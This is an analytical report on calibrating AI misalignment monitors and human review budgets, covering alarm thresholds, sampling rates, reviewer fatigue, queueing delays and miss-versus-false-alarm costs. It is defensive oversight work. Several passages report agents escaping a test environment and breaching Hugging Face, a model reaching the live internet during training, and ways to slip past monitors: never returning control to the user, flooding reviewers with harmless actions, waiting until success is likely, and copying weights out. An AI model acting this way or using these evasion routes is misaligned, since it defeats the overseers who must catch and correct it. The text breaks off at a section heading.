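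The lemma also compares trajectories only within one deployment. If the company could move reviewers between the two deployments, it would have to account for their base rates too. Once each deployment has used its budget, finding one more bad trajectory would take about 180 more reviews in INTERNAL and about 45 in CONSUMER. Moving some reviewers to CONSUMER would therefore catch more bad trajectories in total, but it would be a mistake if a miss in INTERNAL did more than about four times as much harm as a miss in CONSUMER.

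### Rates per check and per trajectory

All these rates count whole trajectories, but many monitors check a trajectory repeatedly as the agent works, and a single alarm sends the whole record to a reviewer. If each of *k* checks on a harmless trajectory has an independent chance *c* of a false alarm, the false-positive rate for the trajectory is

*f* = 1 − (1 − *c*)^*k*

With *c* at 0.1% and 50 checks per trajectory, *f* is about 4.9%. An operator at INTERNAL who mistook 0.1% for the rate per trajectory would expect 20 false alarms a week and get about 975, nearly four times what its reviewers can read. To keep *f* at 1% over 50 checks, *c* must be about 0.02%.

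Longer tasks are more likely to raise a false alarm. If checks were independent and each had a 0.1% false alarm rate, about 1% of harmless trajectories with ten checks would raise an alarm, compared with 39% of those with 500. Checks on the same trajectory are rarely independent, because the same odd instruction may look suspicious at every step. If all the checks on a trajectory always gave the same result, *f* would stay at 0.1%. The true figure is usually between these extremes, so the safest method is to take the highest score from each harmless trajectory and set the threshold from those scores.

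A low catch rate per action can also mislead, by making a monitor look less effective than it is over many actions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and developers' safeguards, examined an incident involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the chain of thought and about 50% when it couldn't, according to Diario TI. If the actions were independent, a 1% rate would give a 63% chance of at least one alarm over 100 actions. But independence is doubtful here, because if the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the first action as justified, it probably did the same for the next one.

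A monitor that checks many messages also catches some harmful trajectories by accident. Pramod and colleagues describe an agent that commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. An ordinary count records a catch even if the monitor first raises an alarm at message 1, before anything harmful has happened. A monitor that checks every message with a 1% false-positive rate would raise an accidental alarm before message 25 in about 21% of such trajectories. With a 0.1% rate, it would do so in about 2%.

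Pramod and colleagues credit a monitor only if its first alarm comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the moment it carries out the goal. In their data, the median window is ten messages when a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, and two when the harmful instruction arrives in a tool's output. All their monitors did poorly at raising the first alarm within the window when the request was split. A late alarm is still useful to an operator who only needs to find out afterwards that something went wrong, but the ordinary catch rate also counts late alarms, so it is too optimistic for an operator who hopes to stop the agent.

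### Monitoring only a sample

An operator can cut the number of alarms without raising the threshold by monitoring only a random share *s* of its traffic. The monitor then catches a share *st* of all bad trajectories, and the budget constraint becomes *sN*(*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*) ≤ *B*. A smaller sample permits a lower threshold. The table shows four ways for CONSUMER to use its 2,000 weekly reviews.

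| Share monitored *s* | False-positive rate *f* | Catch rate *t* within the sample | Overall catch rate *st* | Bad trajectories caught per week |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0.0037% | 27% | 27% | 135 |
| 10% | 0.04% | 50% | 5% | 25 |
| 1% | 0.4% | 73% | 0.7% | 3.6 |
| 0.4% | 1% | 80% | 0.3% | 1.6 |

Sampling is a poor use of reviewers' time because it discards trajectories before anyone knows their scores, including the ones that would have scored highest. If a monitor's scores rank trajectories by likelihood ratio, a strict threshold on all traffic catches at least as much as a loose threshold on part of it that raises the same number of alarms.

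Operators sample anyway, mainly because monitors cost money to run. Having a large model read every token of another large model's work can be expensive. At 0.4% coverage, CONSUMER would pay for 200,000 readings a week instead of 50 million.

Random sampling can also find misconduct that the monitor doesn't recognise. OpenAI's system starts with activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and passes what they flag to a reviewer model. OpenAI is still testing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct, so it also sends the reviewer model a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports. If the probes catch 80% of some kind of misconduct, the sample raises the share that reaches the reviewer model only to 81%. If the probes catch none of it, 5% of cases still reach the reviewer model through the sample.

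A modest random audit is good at finding common failures but almost useless for finding rare ones, because the rarer a problem is, the larger the sample must be. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that auditors check whether researchers understand selected pieces of AI-assisted work. If 25% of these checks would end in failure, 17 checks give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At INTERNAL's base rate of 1 in 1,000, the same chance requires about 4,600 random trajectories, which would take more than 18 weeks to review.

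### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on how the company monitors its internal use of AI. According to rud.is, Anthropic runs two monitors over records of this use after the fact. One, based on Claude Opus 4.6, reads only the model's output, while the other, based on Claude Opus 4.8, also reads the prompt. The share of records they read varies widely by type of traffic. The last column applies *st* to these shares, using an invented catch rate of 80%.

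| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored | Catch rate if *t* is 80% |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent software | Output only | All | 80% |
| Tool calls with significant effects from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% | 20% |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% | 4% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | 0.16% |
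| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently | 0.016% |

About half of all the text from agent software reaches the second monitor at some point. Concentrating on agents makes sense because they can do more damage than a model that only answers questions. An operator that knew the risk of each type of traffic would do best to monitor all of the riskiest type before monitoring any of the next, because the catch rate rises in direct proportion to *s*. Rates such as 0.2% and 0.02% are too low to catch individual cases and are useful mainly for noticing common problems.

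This approach works poorly if the operator misjudges where the risk lies. Both rud.is and Diario TI report that the incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. If Anthropic sampled whole trajectories at that rate, the chance of reading at least one of six bad runs would be about 1%.

The sampling unit also matters. Most of the rates that rud.is lists apply to single outputs or tool calls. If Anthropic sampled single outputs at 0.2%, an agent run with 200 of them would have about a 33% chance of having at least one checked. But that output might be a harmless-looking step in the middle of a break-in, so a higher chance of being sampled doesn't necessarily mean an equally higher chance of being caught.

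These rates are for the system as of mid-July 2026. At the end of August, Anthropic reported that it had expanded this monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced models as agents.

The formula *st* also assumes that traffic escapes monitoring at random. Diario TI describes two outside tests in which it didn't. In March, METR's David Rein found that changing one setting on a user's computer made Anthropic much less likely to monitor the traffic. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research, a group that works on AI control, found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have escaped review between May and July. If that 10% were random, a catch rate of 80% would drop only to 72%. But the testers also found that an agent could escape the monitor every time by never handing control back to the user, which postponed monitoring indefinitely. OpenAI says it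 has fixed most of these faults.

At the end of Anthropic's process, a second stage filters out likely false alarms, and AI control researchers review about 50 trajectories a week by hand. Whether 50 is enough depends on how much of the traffic is monitored. If INTERNAL monitored every trajectory, 50 reviews a week would catch 13 of its 20 bad trajectories, even without a second stage. If it monitored only 0.2% of its traffic, reviewers could read all 40 sampled trajectories each week but would find a bad one only about once every 25 weeks.

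## How reviewers perform when alarms pile up

A tired reviewer may dismiss an alarm they would have confirmed a few hours earlier, but a review budget counts every review as equally good. If reviewers recognise a share *h* of the bad trajectories they open, the monitor and reviewers together catch a share *th* of all bad trajectories. At INTERNAL, where *t* is 80%, the overall catch rate would fall to 56% if reviewers recognised 70% of the bad trajectories they opened.

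Reviewers pay less attention as alarms accumulate, and people overlook things they rarely find. Reviews can also come too late, because a nearly full queue delays urgent cases along with the rest.

### Alarm fatigue

People who hear many alarms that need no action tend to respond to later ones more slowly or less carefully. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues studied this in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015). They filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, and the equipment raised 5,070 alarms in that time. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the general ward needed no action. The researchers timed how long nurses took to check on a patient after a potentially critical alarm that sounded while no clinician was in the room. They grouped these times by how many alarms needing no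 action the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: median response | Intensive care: 75% answered within | Ward: median response | Ward: 75% answered within |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

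The median response time rose tenfold in intensive care, although the last row for intensive care covers only 27 alarms. The median hardly changed on the ward, but the slowest responses there became much slower. The study didn't adjust for how busy the nurses were, so workload may explain part of the pattern.

A later study with the same lead author found that response times rose by 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. But nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms. People can evidently still respond quickly when they know an alarm is serious, which is a reason for operators to label each alarm with the type of misconduct suspected.

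These results carry over only partly. A nurse has to leave other work to answer an alarm, whereas someone reviewing trajectories opens one after another, and for them the greater danger is a wrong verdict. The evidence on verdicts is more mixed. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 people, many of them novices, judged 50 simulated security alarms each. In one group half the alarms were false, and in the other 86% were. The median participant recognised about 85% of the real alarms in both groups. Of the alarms the median participant escalated, 80% were real in the group with fewer false alarms, but only 33% were in the other. Most of that drop follows from the higher share of false alarms. If both groups had wrongly escalated 20% of their false alarms, the figures would still have been about 80% and 40%.

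The group with more false alarms also spent 37% longer on each one, so review capacity can depend on precision. Suppose INTERNAL had estimated its 250 reviews a week from a trial in which half the alarms were real. If its reviewers took 37% longer per alarm in normal work, they would complete only about 180 reviews a week, fewer than the 216 alarms they receive. However, the experiment lasted under an hour and participants spent only seconds on each alarm, so it can't show what happens over a long shift.

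Users who are asked to approve an AI agent's actions have a similar problem. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both call approval fatigue a core vulnerability because users get used to the prompts and start approving without looking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 21 agent systems and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works, the method it rates as most mentally demanding. Alarm reviewers are in a better position because these users are usually trying to finish something else.

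### Why people miss rare targets

Even a fresh reviewer may miss misconduct because it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated it in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, using a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

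Reviewers see only the trajectories that raised an alarm, so the prevalence they face is the precision of the alarms. With thresholds that fit their budgets, this is about 7% at INTERNAL and 8% at CONSUMER. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, most with a low prevalence of 2–5%. They found that rarity raises people's threshold for reporting a target but has no consistent effect on their ROC curve, which describes how well they can tell targets from other items. Professionals showed this shift in threshold about as strongly as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true average may be lower.

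The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones to a hospital's ordinary workload over nine months, keeping cancers to about 1% of all cases. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in one session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. The second session was obviously a test, so prevalence wasn't the only difference, but radiologists would presumably try at least as hard with patients they believed to be real.

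Applying these miss rates to INTERNAL gives a rough estimate of how many bad trajectories reviewers would find. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the monitor flags 12 of the week's 20 bad trajectories and 20 harmless ones. Reviewers who miss 12% of real cases would find 10.6 of the 12. At a rate of 1%, the monitor flags 16 bad trajectories and 200 harmless ones, and reviewers who miss 30% would find 11.2. The lower threshold flags four more bad trajectories a week, but reviewers would find only 0.6 more and do 184 extra reviews. This probably overstates how many they would miss at the lower threshold, since about 7% of INTERNAL's alarms would be real there, rather than 1%.

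A particular kind of misconduct can be much rarer than misconduct overall. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who confirms exaggerated claims of success every day might still overlook an agent's first attempt to copy itself to another computer.

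In most of this research, people search pictures for a few seconds. Reading a trajectory takes longer, and the reviewer already knows from the alarm that something looks suspicious. Email is a closer comparison. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found that people became worse at detecting malicious emails as these became rarer, according to *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*.

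Researchers also disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many misses were hasty responses by people who knew a target was there. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, mainly blame lapses in attention. Requiring reviewers to write a reason before closing an alarm should reduce hasty errors but may do little to prevent mind wandering.

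Reviewers may even become more willing to confirm alarms as real cases become rarer. Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare, was stronger when people learned after every decision whether they were right. Earlier researchers found that in some classification tasks without such feedback, people broadened their idea of the target as it became rarer. Alarm reviewers often never learn whether a dismissal was correct, so they might gradually start confirming milder cases. Measured precision would then hold steady while serious misconduct became less common.

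One remedy is to mix in known cases. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. When they added 50 displays with a known target and pointed it out afterwards, students found more targets in the ordinary displays. The benefit depended on the known targets resembling the real ones, so an operator would need examples of every kind of misconduct it wants to catch. Many countries already require something similar at airports, where software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of bags.

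Operators can also use known cases to measure *h*, much as Evans and colleagues suggest for auditing clinics. Inserting known cases isn't necessarily the best way to raise *h*, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did no better than having two people read each mammogram. But a second reader for every alarm would halve INTERNAL's capacity.

### A simulation of a tiring reviewer

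In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated what happens when a monitor's alarms tire its reviewer. Turan chose 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them hard cases, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions that should be blocked. Fixed rules gave the clear cases a risk score from 0 to 100, and Claude Haiku scored the rest. Actions that reached the threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the others ran automatically.

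A dangerous action could therefore get through because its score was too low or because the reviewer wrongly approved it. After a load of *ℓ* reviews, the reviewer's chance of stopping a dangerous action was

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

where *C* is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With *C* at 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 actions, stops only half of the dangerous ones by the 50th, and stops 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan tried different thresholds and recorded the share of dangerous actions that got through.

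| Capacity *C* | Safest share of actions to send for review | Danger getting through at that share | Danger getting through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything for review was less safe at all three capacities, because harmless actions used up attention that the dangerous ones needed. However, Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and acknowledges that the peak follows directly from this assumption. The formula also has no term for rest. The percentages can't be applied to INTERNAL, which flags about 1% of its traffic, whereas Turan's test set consists mostly of dangerous actions.

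The formula can still show how the same thing might happen at INTERNAL. Suppose one person reviews all its alarms over five working days, tires after 25 reviews and recovers fully overnight. At 50 alarms a day, the monitor flags 16.2 bad trajectories a week and the reviewer recognises 87% of them, finding 14.1. At 30 alarms a day, the monitor flags 15.4, but the reviewer recognises 99% and finds 15.3. With this invented capacity, the company would catch more misconduct by raising its threshold.

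An attacker could also tire the reviewer deliberately by hiding one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. In Turan's simulation of this attack, with *C* at 25, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success when the monitor sent 88% of harmless actions for review. When the monitor sent 26%, the attack did not succeed until the stream reached about 100 actions.

### When reviewers disagree

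Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers: one cautious, one pragmatic and one focused on compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona labeled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Because these are AI personas, an operator can't infer from the figure how much a team of people would disagree.

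The hospital study by Bonafide and colleagues suggests that people can agree closely when they have written definitions and train together. Research assistants judged whether each alarm needed action, and a physician checked their verdicts. The assistants matched the physician on about 97% of both kinds of alarm, and only 54 of 4,674 alarms needed another opinion. Agreement would probably have been lower if the physician had not seen the assistants' verdicts first.

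Disagreement between reviewers can look like a change in the monitor. If one reviewer at INTERNAL would confirm 16 of a week's 216 alarms and another only 10, measured precision would drop from 7.4% to 4.6% whenever the second took over. The company could detect the disagreement by having both review the same small sample of alarms.

### Waiting in the queue

Reviewers who never make a mistake can still be too late. If alarms arrive at an average rate *λ* and reviewers can complete them at a rate *μ*, a simple queueing model gives the average time from alarm to completed review as

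1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

At INTERNAL, *μ* is 250 a week. The average time is 1/34 of a week (about 5 hours) with 216 alarms a week, and 1/10 of a week (about 17 hours) with 240.

In the model, one reviewer is on duty at all times and takes alarms in the order they arrive. Review times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 40 minutes, and alarms arrive independently at a constant average rate. The last column of the next table comes from the example's invented ROC curve.

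| Alarms per week | Share of capacity | Average time to completion | Share taking over 24 hours | Bad trajectories flagged per week |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 125 | 50% | 1.3 hours | Almost none | 15.1 |
| 175 | 70% | 2.2 hours | Almost none | 15.7 |
| 200 | 80% | 3.4 hours | 0.1% | 15.9 |
| 216 | 86% | 4.9 hours | 0.8% | 16.0 |
| 240 | 96% | 17 hours | 24% | 16.2 |
| 245 | 98% | 34 hours | 49% | 16.2 |

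Going from 216 alarms to 240 flags about one more bad trajectory every six or seven weeks and more than triples the average delay.

Real delays are likely to be longer. Few teams review alarms around the clock (OpenAI's system mostly alerts people only during working hours), so an alarm on Friday evening may wait until Monday. Alarms also tend to come in bursts, which lengthens the wait. A standard approximation multiplies the average wait by (*c*ₐ² + *c*ₛ²)/2, where *c*ₐ is the standard deviation of the gaps between alarms divided by their mean, and *c*ₛ is the same ratio for review times. Both are 1 in the table. If *c*ₐ were 2, the average time to completion would rise to about 11 hours at 216 alarms and 41 hours at 240.

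Reviewers can get to urgent alarms sooner by taking them out of turn. If INTERNAL had 240 alarms a week and its reviewers always opened the most serious tenth first, those would take about 1.4 hours on average and the others about 18.5 hours. This only helps if the score or label correctly identifies the urgent alarms.

### How much capacity to leave unused

A reasonable plan for INTERNAL is to schedule 200 reviews a week, about 80% of its nominal capacity, and use 20 of them for known bad trajectories. That leaves 180 for real alarms, 28% below the nominal limit. The monitor would flag about one fewer bad trajectory every four weeks than it does at 216 alarms, but the average time to completion would fall to 3.4 hours, and about 18% of the trajectories reviewers read would be bad, compared with 7% now. The known bad trajectories are needed because a slightly higher threshold shortens the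 queue but barely changes the proportion of real cases among the alarms.

The evidence on fatigue is too thin to justify a fixed extra allowance, so the company should monitor reviewers for signs of fatigue. Two of the warning signs in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) are the share of alerts that nobody decides on and the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, each compared with a limit that suits the site. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether people disagree with an AI system less often over time, and rotating people between tasks. At INTERNAL, the clearest warning would be reviewers recognising fewer of the known cases late in a shift. If that happens, the company should shorten shifts or raise the threshold further.

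CONSUMER can run closer to its limit. With eight reviewers on duty at a time, it would complete the average review in under three hours even at 96% of capacity, if its alarms arrived independently. But real cases are about as rare among its alarms as among INTERNAL's, so it needs known cases just as much. Each week, its 1,626 alarms and 180 known cases would fill about 90% of its 2,000 reviews.

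## Weighing missed cases against false alarms

The review plans for INTERNAL and CONSUMER fill most of the reviewers' time. Whether that time is well spent depends on how much harm a missed trajectory does and how much a false alarm does. With an estimate of both, a company can work out how many alarms to aim for and then check whether its reviewers can handle them.

### The cost rule

Suppose that, given everything the monitor has read, a trajectory has a probability *q* of being bad. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)C_FA, because the alarm is wasted only if the trajectory is harmless. Staying silent has an expected cost of *q*C_M. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

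*q* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

If the two errors are equally bad, the operator should raise an alarm only when the trajectory is more likely bad than not. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a probability of 0.1% is enough. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this rule for automated decisions in general. One of its examples is a large credit card payment, which a bank may be right to refuse even though it is probably legitimate.

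C_M is how much worse it is to miss a bad trajectory than to catch it, which is usually less than the whole harm. Elkan warns that people often measure costs from inconsistent baselines. In a well-known German credit dataset, refusing a good customer has a cost but refusing a bad one does not, although the bank's cash position is the same after either refusal. An operator would make a similar mistake by counting the review of a false alarm but not the review of a real one. If a missed trajectory does 1,001 units of harm, and catching it prevents all of that harm but requires a review that counts as one unit, C_M is 1,000.

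A monitor's score isn't a probability, so most operators will need the rule in a form that uses the ROC curve. The expected cost of errors per trajectory is

*p*(1 − *t*)C_M + (1 − *p*)*f*C_FA

Lowering the threshold raises both *t* and *f*. It pays to keep lowering it until the extra catches are worth no more than the extra false alarms, which happens where the slope of the ROC curve is

d*t*/d*f* = ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (C_FA/C_M)

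The curve is steep at low false-positive rates and flattens as the threshold drops. Its slope at any point equals the likelihood ratio of the trajectories at that threshold, so the two forms of the rule agree.

The base rate and the harm from each kind of error affect the best threshold only in combination, as Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out. If already rare misconduct becomes ten times rarer and each miss becomes ten times as harmful, the best threshold barely changes. CONSUMER's base rate is a hundredth of INTERNAL's, so the two should share a threshold only if a miss at CONSUMER is a hundred times as harmful as one at INTERNAL.

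Even a monitor that gives true probabilities needs adjusting when it moves between deployments, because their base rates differ. Elkan proves a formula for the adjustment.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, defines the operator's aim in two ways: to maximize the benefit of catches minus the burden of false alarms and of running the monitor, or to get the highest catch rate within a false-alarm budget. Gao's experiments use the second definition and don't measure those burdens. Running the monitor can take a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). But if the monitor reads everything anyway, it uses the same computing power at every threshold, so this affects whether to monitor but not where to set the threshold.

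### When costs bind and when capacity does

The next table applies the rule to the example's ROC curve. One review costs 1 unit, and a false alarm costs nothing beyond the review. The values of C_M are invented.

| Deployment | C_M | Raise an alarm if *q* exceeds | Best *f* | Catch rate *t* | False alarms per week | Reviews available |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| INTERNAL | 100 | 1% | 0.74% | 78% | 150 | 250 |
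| INTERNAL | 1,000 | 0.1% | 4.5% | 88% | 900 | 250 |
| CONSUMER | 10 | 9% | 0.0005% | 14% | 250 | 2,000 |
| CONSUMER | 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 36% | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| CONSUMER | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 60% | 50,000 | 2,000 |

With C_M at 1,000, INTERNAL's best slope is about 1, so the company would ideally flag every trajectory that looks more likely than average to be bad. That would produce about 900 false alarms a week, but its reviewers can read only 250 alarms in total, so the company has to stay near *f* = 1%.

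The slope there is still about 6.9, so the next trajectory below the threshold has roughly a 1 in 150 chance of being bad. An extra review is therefore worth about 7 units on average and uses 1, which gives the company a reason to hire more reviewers. This value falls as reviewers work further down the list, to between 5 and 6 units once they use all 250 reviews and to 1 unit at *f* = 4.5%.

If a miss costs only 10 units, CONSUMER's best false-positive rate is about 0.0005%. That rate produces 250 false alarms and 68 real ones a week and leaves more than 80% of its reviewers' time unused. Raising the rate to the 0.003% that the budget allows would catch 58 more bad trajectories, saving 580 units, but the 1,250 extra false alarms would cost 1,250 units, so the cost of reviews limits the rate before the budget does.

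However, if the company has already paid its reviewers and has no other work for them, an extra review costs it almost nothing, so they may as well keep reading. Counting each review as one unit of cost makes sense only if the reviewers could do something else of value. In this example they could, because INTERNAL needs about 670 more reviews a week to reach its best threshold and CONSUMER has nearly 1,700 to spare. Some of CONSUMER's reviewers would have to learn to read agents' code, which takes longer to read than a chat.

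If a miss at CONSUMER costs 1,000 units, its best false-positive rate rises to about 0.1%. That would produce 50,000 false alarms a week, 25 times what its reviewers can read, so review capacity would again be the limit. At *f* = 0.003%, an extra review would be worth about 27 times its cost, compared with about a quarter of its cost when a miss costs 10 units. The same team could therefore be far too large or far too small, depending on the cost of a miss, which nobody has measured.

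Pramod and colleagues say that in practice the false-positive rate is set by review capacity rather than by a precision target. That describes INTERNAL well, but it's a poor guide for a deployment that has plenty of reviewers and where missed cases do little harm. A company that always uses its whole review budget there spends more on reviews than it saves.

### What makes a miss expensive

The first consideration is what the model can reach. OpenAI says it treated its internal deployments and most advanced training runs as its riskiest workloads because they can combine strong capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. An agent that can merge code or read passwords can do damage on its own, while a model that can only write text to one person usually needs that person's help.

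A developer can therefore lower C_M by taking access away. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A missed attempt to attack an outside company does much less harm if the model can't connect to one. But C_M stays lower only while the isolation holds. Business Today reported in *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* that a model in training got onto the live internet in September through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates web addresses. An estimate of C_M should include some chance that the isolation fails.

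Whether an action can be undone matters as much as access. If the monitor misses an agent deleting a file that has a backup, someone loses an hour restoring it, but nobody can get back customer records or model weights that an agent has sent to an outside server.

The loss from missing a given act also depends on how soon someone would have reviewed the alarm. OpenAI replayed its agents' July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face through its newer monitoring system. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. Catching the escape at that point could have prevented the break-in. A reviewer who opened the same alarm two days later could only have helped to clean up, so slow reviews reduce the benefit of a catch and therefore lower C_M.

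The harm from a missed case also depends on how many people it affects. A bad answer in a chat usually harms the person who asked, while a backdoor that an internal agent slips into a product can reach every customer. But a chat can also help someone plan an attack on many people, and an operator should estimate the harm from such cases separately.

### What makes a false alarm expensive

The example so far sets the cost of a false alarm at one unit, the cost of a review. The true cost depends on what the alarm triggers. The next table keeps C_M at 1,000 and lists four possible responses at INTERNAL, with invented costs.

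| Response to an alarm | C_FA | Respond if *q* exceeds | Best *f* | False alarms per week |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Save the record in a log | 0.01 | 0.001% | 100% | 19,980 |
| Put it in the review queue | 1 | 0.1% | 4.5% | 900 |
| Wake an engineer | 50 | 4.8% | 0.19% | 38 |
| Stop the agent's work | 200 | 17% | 0.05% | 11 |

One monitor can therefore have several thresholds, with each higher threshold triggering a more disruptive response. The table overstates the benefit of the milder responses because it uses the same figure for prevented harm for all four. A log prevents no harm until someone reads it, and a queued alarm may be reviewed too late. A company comparing responses should give each its own C_M, equal to the harm that response would prevent.

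The same reasoning explains why a first automatic check can be so sensitive. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's activation probes are meant to catch as many risks as possible, even if that means some false alarms. A false alarm at that stage uses some computing time but doesn't require anyone's attention.

False alarms are especially harmful when they stop a customer's work. OpenAI's system can halt a conversation between a customer's software and an OpenAI model. *Misalignment monitoring*, the company's guide for software developers, warns that the system may flag legitimate activity and that there is no general way to resume a halted conversation. For some types of request, the system sends only an alert. A customer whose agent stops halfway through moving a database may lose much more than the price of a review, and stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already done.

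A false alarm in a chat product also intrudes on a user's privacy, because someone at the company reads a private conversation in which nothing was wrong. The company may count only the reviewer's wages, but most users would want it to count the intrusion too.

### When the same failure keeps coming back

So far each miss has counted as a separate loss. But many failures recur. A flaw in training may lead a model to skip the same safety check whenever it meets a certain kind of task, and the company needs to catch it only once to start fixing it. If the monitor catches each case with probability *t*, and the cases are independent, the chance of catching at least one of *k* is

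1 − (1 − *t*)^*k*

At CONSUMER, *t* is about 25% at the threshold that fits its budget. Ten repeats give a 94% chance of at least one catch, and the monitor would miss three cases on average before its first catch. At the stricter threshold that suits a C_M of 10, *t* is 14%, but ten repeats still give a 77% chance and twenty give 95%.

This makes a low catch rate far more tolerable in a deployment with heavy traffic and mild harms. It also makes each catch more valuable, because it may prevent many later cases. OpenAI describes an example in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks, OpenAI staff saw failures that its tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and improved the model's training before restoring limited access. *Misalignment classifiers*, a research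 post about AI systems that judge whether an agent broke its rules knowingly, says that evidence of an agent scheming can justify costly steps such as withdrawing it.

A reviewer has to recognise the case and act on it. If reviewers recognise only 70% of the bad trajectories they open, the chance of finding at least one of the ten drops from 94% to 85%. If all ten occur within an hour, they may also do all their harm before anyone opens the first alarm.

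Repeated attempts also produce more false alarms, so if a company stops a task after a single alarm, an agent that retries often will lose a lot of legitimate work.

The calculation fails for an act that needs to succeed only once, such as an agent copying its own weights to an outside server, because the agent has no reason to repeat it. At INTERNAL, with a catch rate of 80%, such an act has a 20% chance of getting through, and catching the agent later would not reverse it. If an agent makes repeated attempts, each of which succeeds unseen with probability *s* or gets caught with probability *c*, the chance that it succeeds before anyone catches it is *s*/(*s* + *c*). With *s* at 5% and *c* at 25%, that is about 17%. *Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how developers could argue that an AI system is safe, also describes models that wait to attempt harm until they believe they are likely to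 succeed. Such a model would make few failed attempts for the monitor to catch.

It also fails when the monitor misses the repeats for the same reason. Suppose there are two equally common groups of failures, and the monitor catches half the cases in one group and none in the other. Its average catch rate is still 25%, but the chance of catching at least one of ten repeats of a randomly chosen failure is only about 50%. If it catches every case of a quarter of the kinds of failure and none of the rest, that chance stays at 25% however often the failure recurs.

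*Safety Cases* compares independent failures to a car with a separate brake on each wheel, which can still stop safely when one brake fails. The comparison doesn't hold if one strategy fools every monitor at once. Repeats of a single failure often share a cause, as the actions in one trajectory do, so an operator should treat 94% as the best case. To test this, the operator could take ten real examples of one failure and check whether the monitor catches only some of them, or instead catches all ten or misses all ten.

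### Should a catastrophic miss mean flagging everything?

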